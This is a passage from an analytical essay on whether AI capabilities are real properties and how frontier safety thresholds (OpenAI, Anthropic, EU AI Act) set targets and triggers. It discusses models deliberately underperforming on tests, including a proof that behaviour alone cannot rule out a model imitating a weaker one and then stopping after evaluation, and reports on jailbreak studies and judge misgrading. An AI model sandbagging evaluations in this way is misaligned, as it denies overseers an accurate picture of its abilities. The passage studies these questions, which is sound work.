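Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models often needed only one demonstration to recover most of their performance on tasks with long answers. An instrumentalist can add a rule to their forecasts, such as "models that improve this quickly on a few tasks usually improve on others". But they have to accept without explanation that some models need one example and others thousands. A realist can explain the difference by what each model already contained.

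In the same experiments, training on one subject often restored performance in others. This seems to support causal realism, since a single ability could lie behind all the subjects, but one obstacle could also have been blocking several separate abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to underperform across subjects, so it wouldn't be surprising if removing one obstacle helped everywhere. An ordinary model, which hasn't been trained this way, may fail a hacking test and a chemistry test for unrelated reasons.

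### Two models with the same record

Suppose models A and B each fail to break into any of 20 test networks in March and give the same answers. In April, evaluators give both models the same new software. A now breaks into eight of the networks and B into none. If the models were equally good, all eight successes would come from A only about 0.2% of the time, so the difference probably isn't luck.

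A realist would say that A could already do in March what B couldn't, provided that the software didn't supply the missing skill. An instrumentalist can also say that A's test was misleading. But any method that used only the March answers would have made the same prediction for both models, and so been wrong about at least one. To do better, the instrumentalist would need information about how the models were trained or what was inside them. That information is about the models themselves, which makes it harder to claim that the forecasts concern only results.

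In the most worrying version of this case, A fails on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of why behaviour alone can't rule this out. For example, a woman with normal sight who knows what a colour-blind person sees can answer a colour-blindness test as that person would. But a colour-blind man can't pretend to have normal sight if the test is thorough, because some pictures that require different answers look the same to him.

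Mahran describes models by the inputs they can tell apart. A model that can make every distinction a weaker model makes could, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's answers. No evaluator who sees only the answers could then know which model they were testing. But a model that misses a distinction can't hide this from an evaluator who tests the right pair of inputs. Tests can therefore show that a model makes a distinction, but they can't show that it misses one unless the model cooperates.

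Mahran concludes that a safety case which tries to show an inability from behaviour alone has to assume this cooperation. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in Claude Opus 5. That is evidence for the assumption, and the model's low scores alone could not have provided it.

The proof doesn't directly measure competence, because telling inputs apart is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. It shows that perfect imitation of a weaker model is possible, but not that any model would attempt it or know the weaker model well enough to succeed. The proof also applies only to a fixed model, and fine-tuning changes the model, so it may expose an ability that tests of the original could not.

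A model that imitated a weaker one perfectly and forever would do no more harm than the weaker one. The dangerous model is one that stops imitating at some point after the tests. It differs from a model that is actually weak in what it would do in that later situation, which is the kind of fact that dispositional realists believe in. Many small differences in the weights could explain why the two models would behave differently, so the case gives no special support to causal realism.

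Mahran's analysis suggests that causal realists would face a similar problem if they tried to settle such cases by looking inside the model. If a tool for reading a model's internals finds a distinction, the model makes it, but a tool that finds nothing may have missed something unless it captures everything in the part of the model it reads.

### How far each premise holds

The first premise holds for almost any failed test, although evaluators have less reason for doubt when their access is better than the attackers'. The second holds once the speaker specifies the other protocol, and "any feasible elicitation" is too vague to specify one. The third holds against strict operationalism, but predictive instrumentalists already accept it.

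The fourth is the weakest. Comparing different models under the same protocol supports a version in which the statement is true partly because of the model. This leads to dispositional realism, though an instrumentalist can still avoid it by declining to explain why some forecasts are reliable. Causal realism would also require evidence of a shared inner state, which doubt about elicitation does not provide.

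## What a capability threshold measures and when it should apply

A company can follow the rule "add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on this hacking test" without deciding whether capabilities are real, because a realist and an operationalist would act on the same score in the same way. But somebody chose the test and the number because they were worried about a danger, perhaps that criminals will use a model to hack hospitals. The danger a threshold is meant to prevent is its target, and the observation that makes the company act is its trigger. A trigger might be a test score, the amount of computing power used in training, or a failure to rule the danger out.

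Many ordinary laws work like this. Britain doesn't let most people drive a car before they are 17, because younger people are more likely to drive recklessly. A police officer can enforce this limit by checking a date of birth, without assessing the driver's judgement or having a theory of recklessness. But someone who thinks 17 is too young needs such a theory, or at least accident figures, because dates of birth alone can't show that the limit is wrong.

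*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad trigger. The researchers had five copies of a small model attack GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, making 225 attempts on each to get explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with hacking. Other models judged that 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude had worked. One of the researchers then read every answer counted as a success and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. The judges had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for help. A buyer who rejected any model that the judges scored above 30% would have rejected both.

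(The reader went through the answers once and kept no record of each decision. Two automated graders that scored every answer put Claude at 4.9% and 11.6%, and GPT-4o at about 43%, so the gap is probably real even if the zero isn't.)

A strict operationalist could say only that the judge and the reader measured different things. To call the 30% rule a mistake, a critic has to care about something other than the judge's score. An instrumentalist can object that the score poorly predicts how much harmful help people will get, without appealing to a hidden property of the model.

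A trigger based on a test score can also go off when the model hasn't changed, because the score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of a test's easy questions correctly and 30% of its hard ones. It scores 60% if half the questions are easy and 75% if three-quarters are. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that a measure of capability, unlike a raw score, shouldn't depend on this mix.

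### How companies and the EU word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly separates capability thresholds from the test scores that suggest a model has reached them. Its "capability thresholds" describe what a model might do alone or help someone do. Its "indicative thresholds" are scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached one of those levels. If a model scores below them, a group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it is below the capability threshold. The leaders can also ask for deeper testing by experts, and they decide by "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

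Other developers and the EU also distinguish the danger from the signs of it, though their wording differs.

| Threshold | Target | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Test scores, expert testing and overall judgement |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish | The same |
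| Anthropic, higher weapons threshold | Replacing world-leading specialists in the development of new weapons | Overall judgement, drawing on tests and comparisons with earlier models |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity (2025 version) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests with alert levels |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission |

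Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Under Article 52, the developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Act therefore treats the amount of computing as evidence of risk rather than as the risk itself.

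The target in Article 3(64) is the ability of the best models, so it also rises as they improve. The figure of 10²⁵, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it. When the Commission designates a model on other grounds, it can consider how many business customers the model has, which is not a property of the model.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice. This means using state-of-the-art elicitation to limit under-elicitation and sandbagging, and matching the effort that relevant attackers could make. OpenAI similarly says its tests should approximate what an attacker could extract, using the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound. Realists can read these rules as instructions for finding a hidden ability, while instrumentalists can read them as instructions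 for forecasting what attackers will achieve.

Many targets are too vague for outsiders to judge whether the triggers are good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores rely partly on the assessors' judgement and cover written commitments, not what companies do. Several frameworks have changed since. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

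### Help depends on who is getting it

A threshold for substantial help concerns the difference that a model makes:

help = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

Both probabilities depend on the attacker, the other tools available and the defences. A model might raise a novice's chance of breaking into a company from 1% to 6%, and a professional's from 60% to 61%. If the company fixes its weakest systems, the novice's chance might be close to zero with or without the model. The novice biology trial was designed to measure such a difference, but only for one kind of user in one laboratory.

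What a model is compared with matters as much as who the attacker is. Suppose three companies sell equally helpful models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, because criminals would switch to one of the others. OpenAI's threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

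So help to an attacker depends on both the model and its circumstances, but a realist can still call it real. A key can no longer open a door once somebody changes the lock, but the key hasn't changed, and its shape is as real as before. On this view, the model likewise contributes something real, and the threshold concerns what that contribution can do in particular circumstances.

A model can therefore cross a threshold after release because someone builds better tools, or drop below it because defenders improve. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this, since the company promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess a model if, for example, it releases the weights. The framework's Critical level for cybersecurity also refers to "hardened" systems. If models help defenders fix their software, the typical hardened system will become harder to attack. A model that met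 the description in 2026 might then not meet it in 2028.

Even the model's own contribution may not be specifically dangerous. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that many "dangerous capabilities" are applications of ordinary ones. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's Risk Report says its system cards test for capabilities with "dangerous as well as beneficial uses". A realist could therefore believe that skill at reading code is a real property and that "offensive cyber capability" is a label for one use of it.

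Riegler and colleagues go further and treat capability as a joint property of the model, the scaffold and the test. They built a program around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters and had the whole system search about 550 lines of code for nine planted flaws. It found all nine. Without the hand-built components, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines. The perfect score is weak evidence of the system's ability because they had improved it over five versions against the same nine flaws. But the gap between the two results shows that a single score for a model can include work done by other software.

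They conclude that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic", which doesn't follow. They kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, so they could measure only the scaffold's contribution. They acknowledge that they can't say whether a larger model would have found the flaws by itself. If it would have, the difference between the two models would be as real as the difference between the two scaffolds.

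Their finding is a stronger objection to triggers based on computing power. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original computing power. Writing scaffolding requires no training, so this trigger would miss a change that raised the system's score from zero to nine. Riegler and colleagues want whoever assembles the system to assess what it can do, at least when others will rely on the result.

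### A real quantity with a chosen cut-off

Someone can be a realist about hacking ability and still regard the line between High and Critical as a convention. Similarly, the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood is real, but lawmakers choose the legal limit. A driver with 60 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood is over the limit in Scotland, where it is 50, but under it in England, where it is 80.

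Some conventions for setting a threshold are better than others. If a slightly more capable model raised novices' chance of making a weapon from 2% to 40%, nearly everyone would want the threshold to come before that jump. If the chance rose smoothly, no point would stand out, and a company would have to consider how much harm it was willing to risk, which realism about capabilities doesn't determine.

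Companies sometimes move or remove capability thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions, and this did not make any model more or less dangerous.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

A trigger can work before anyone knows whether a model has reached the target, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it ran as an agent. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards should start when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

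On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By then the company was rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, because the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, had pointed out that it hadn't yet specified them. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model got that far. So it was deciding what its highest level required while a model was approaching that level, when a company has the most to lose from strict requirements.

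On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and found and used two unreported flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

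These successes are easier to interpret than failures would be, but OpenAI's conclusion still goes beyond them. The definition requires attacks of every severity on "many" critical systems, and the post describes a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as many. A positive finding can therefore rest on extrapolation too, although a false positive usually leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

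OpenAI had continued some training, so Astra's weights may have changed between the two dates. If they had not, a realist would say that Astra was already Critical on 7 August and that OpenAI found out later. An instrumentalist would say that OpenAI became more confident in its forecast of what people could do with Astra. The stricter controls began before OpenAI had good enough evidence for either statement.

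The wording also leaves some doubt about what the Critical label applies to. The first part of the framework's definition concerns a "tool-augmented model". The September post says "the model", but explains that Astra can make such attacks "with the right tools and access". The published scores came from a version with special access for security work, not from the default product. OpenAI applied the label to Astra, then relied on safeguards to keep most customers from using the abilities that led to it.

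Those safeguards don't remove the capability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation illustrates why OpenAI also needs the classifiers and account monitoring it uses to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

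OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical designation when Astra came out on 3 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised security model and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review before each stage from research to release. It said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while working to meet its safety standards. A single threshold matters less under such a system, because a model can fail a review without reaching a new level.

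### One weapons threshold reached and a higher one not

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons as reached and the higher one as not reached. The conclusion about the higher threshold requires much better evidence, because if it is wrong, Anthropic has left out safeguards that were needed, whereas a mistake about the lower threshold would mean it had added unnecessary ones.

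Since at least 2025, Anthropic has treated uncertainty about whether a model needs stricter safeguards as enough reason to apply them, without having to show that the model is dangerous. It applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of the higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, and in its list of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says the revision will "better track the threat model of concern". This makes sense only if Anthropic meant the threshold to track something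 that the old wording didn't fully capture. But a model that gave a moderately resourced team a lot of help without being able to replace world-leading specialists might have reached the old threshold and not the new one, so outsiders have reason to compare the two versions closely.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds don't describe a model. Its threshold for AI research concerns AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The pace of that progress also depends on the number of chips and researchers.

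Anthropic had already found an earlier version of this threshold hard to use. In February it said that confidently concluding a model had not crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, likewise notes that the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessments of overall risk.

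### When a probability of 1% is enough

"Cannot rule out" is a poor trigger if anyone takes it literally, since nobody can completely rule out anything. A company needs to say how likely the danger must be before it acts.

Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous enough to need a safeguard. Leaving out a safeguard that turns out to be necessary costs L, and adding one that turns out to be needless costs C. On average, leaving it out costs pL and adding it costs (1 − p)C. The safeguard is worthwhile if

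pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + L).

If missing a capability does 100 times as much harm as adding a needless safeguard, the company should add the safeguard whenever p, the probability that the model has the capability, is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 2%, leaving the safeguard out does about twice as much harm on average as adding it. If the safeguard would prevent only half the harm from a missed capability, the cut-off rises to 1/51, or about 2%.

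Realists can take p as the probability that the model has the capability, and instrumentalists as the probability that somebody will use it to cause the harm. The rule works with either reading, but both require an estimate of p, and tests may not bring it low enough. In the invented example, the expert team's failed campaign lowered the probability of danger from 50% to 10%. A second failure would lower it to about 1.2%, which is still too high. A third would bring it below 1%, but only if the three campaigns didn't share a blind spot.

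By this rule, OpenAI was right to tighten its controls on 7 August if it thought there was at least a 5% chance that Astra was Critical and the cost ratio was near 100, but it didn't publish either figure.

### Margins that swallow the scale

Companies can also act early by setting the trigger some margin below the level they think is dangerous. In the earlier case, 60% would indicate danger and better elicitation might add 15 points. If the model might also gain ten points before the next test, the trigger should be 35%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends such margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, and the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to allow for under-elicitation when setting their margins.

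It is hard to know how large a margin to use. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of hacking tasks by 66 points. A developer who allowed for another jump that large would have to subtract 66 from 60, which puts the trigger below zero, so even a model that scored zero would set it off.

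The main objection to precaution is that it would make thresholds apply to every model. Evaluators can always doubt that they have elicited a model's full capabilities, so if doubt is enough to apply a threshold, thresholds will stop distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones. Staff who see an alarm for every model may also stop taking alarms seriously.

The decision rule partly addresses this. GPT-2 might conceivably help someone attack a company, but few people would put the probability near 1%. A large jump for one model on one test is a reason to widen the margin for similar models and tasks, not to assume the worst about every model. Evaluators can estimate how often such jumps occur, though they have few cases to work from.

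Companies can also decide on each safeguard separately, because the probability of danger that justifies a safeguard depends on how burdensome it is. If missing a danger is 10,000 times as bad as keeping extra records unnecessarily, the company should keep them once the probability reaches about 0.01%. If missing the danger is only five times as bad as cancelling a release unnecessarily, the company should cancel only if the probability is above about 17%. As evidence of danger grows, a company can add more burdensome measures.

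Safeguards can have considerable downsides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The safeguards will interrupt some defenders, and an attacker may get in through a flaw those defenders fail to fix. AI can help find such flaws, as when OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious ones in the Firefox browser. Leaving these lost benefits out of C would make it look too small and the safeguards too attractive.

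For the worst harms, though, the objection is partly right. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a needless safeguard, the cut-off is about one in a million, and no realistic series of tests will bring a powerful model below that. A company that accepts those figures should put the safeguard on all its powerful models and focus on checking that it works. The threshold would then matter mainly for the more expensive measures.

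### Restricting access as a hedge

Limiting who can use a model is the most burdensome measure short of cancelling its release. Riegler and colleagues doubt that this controls offensive capability, because that capability depends so much on the software around the model. They still accept that restricting access is "a rational hedge", because a developer's tests give only a lower bound on what other people may get the model to do.

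They think the hedge gains less time than its supporters hope. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On 30 April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had done about as well on expert hacking tasks, scoring 71.4% against Mythos Preview's 68.6%, and had also finished The Last Ones. Keeping one model private may still delay particular attacks on particular products, but it could not keep that level of ability from spreading.

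A supporter could reply that most attackers can't build good scaffolding, so withholding the best model leaves them with very little. Riegler and colleagues answer that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build it or pay someone who can. That may be true of cyberattacks, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology is explicitly about novices. Their answer also weakens if somebody publishes good scaffolding, as they expect, because novices can then use it and access to the model becomes their main remaining obstacle.

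One advantage of limited access is that a company can reverse it. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders later. If those testers find a new danger, OpenAI can decide not to extend access, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't take them back. But a company that restricts a model also decides who may examine it. Independent evaluators need access to check an inability claim, possibly more than ordinary customers get.
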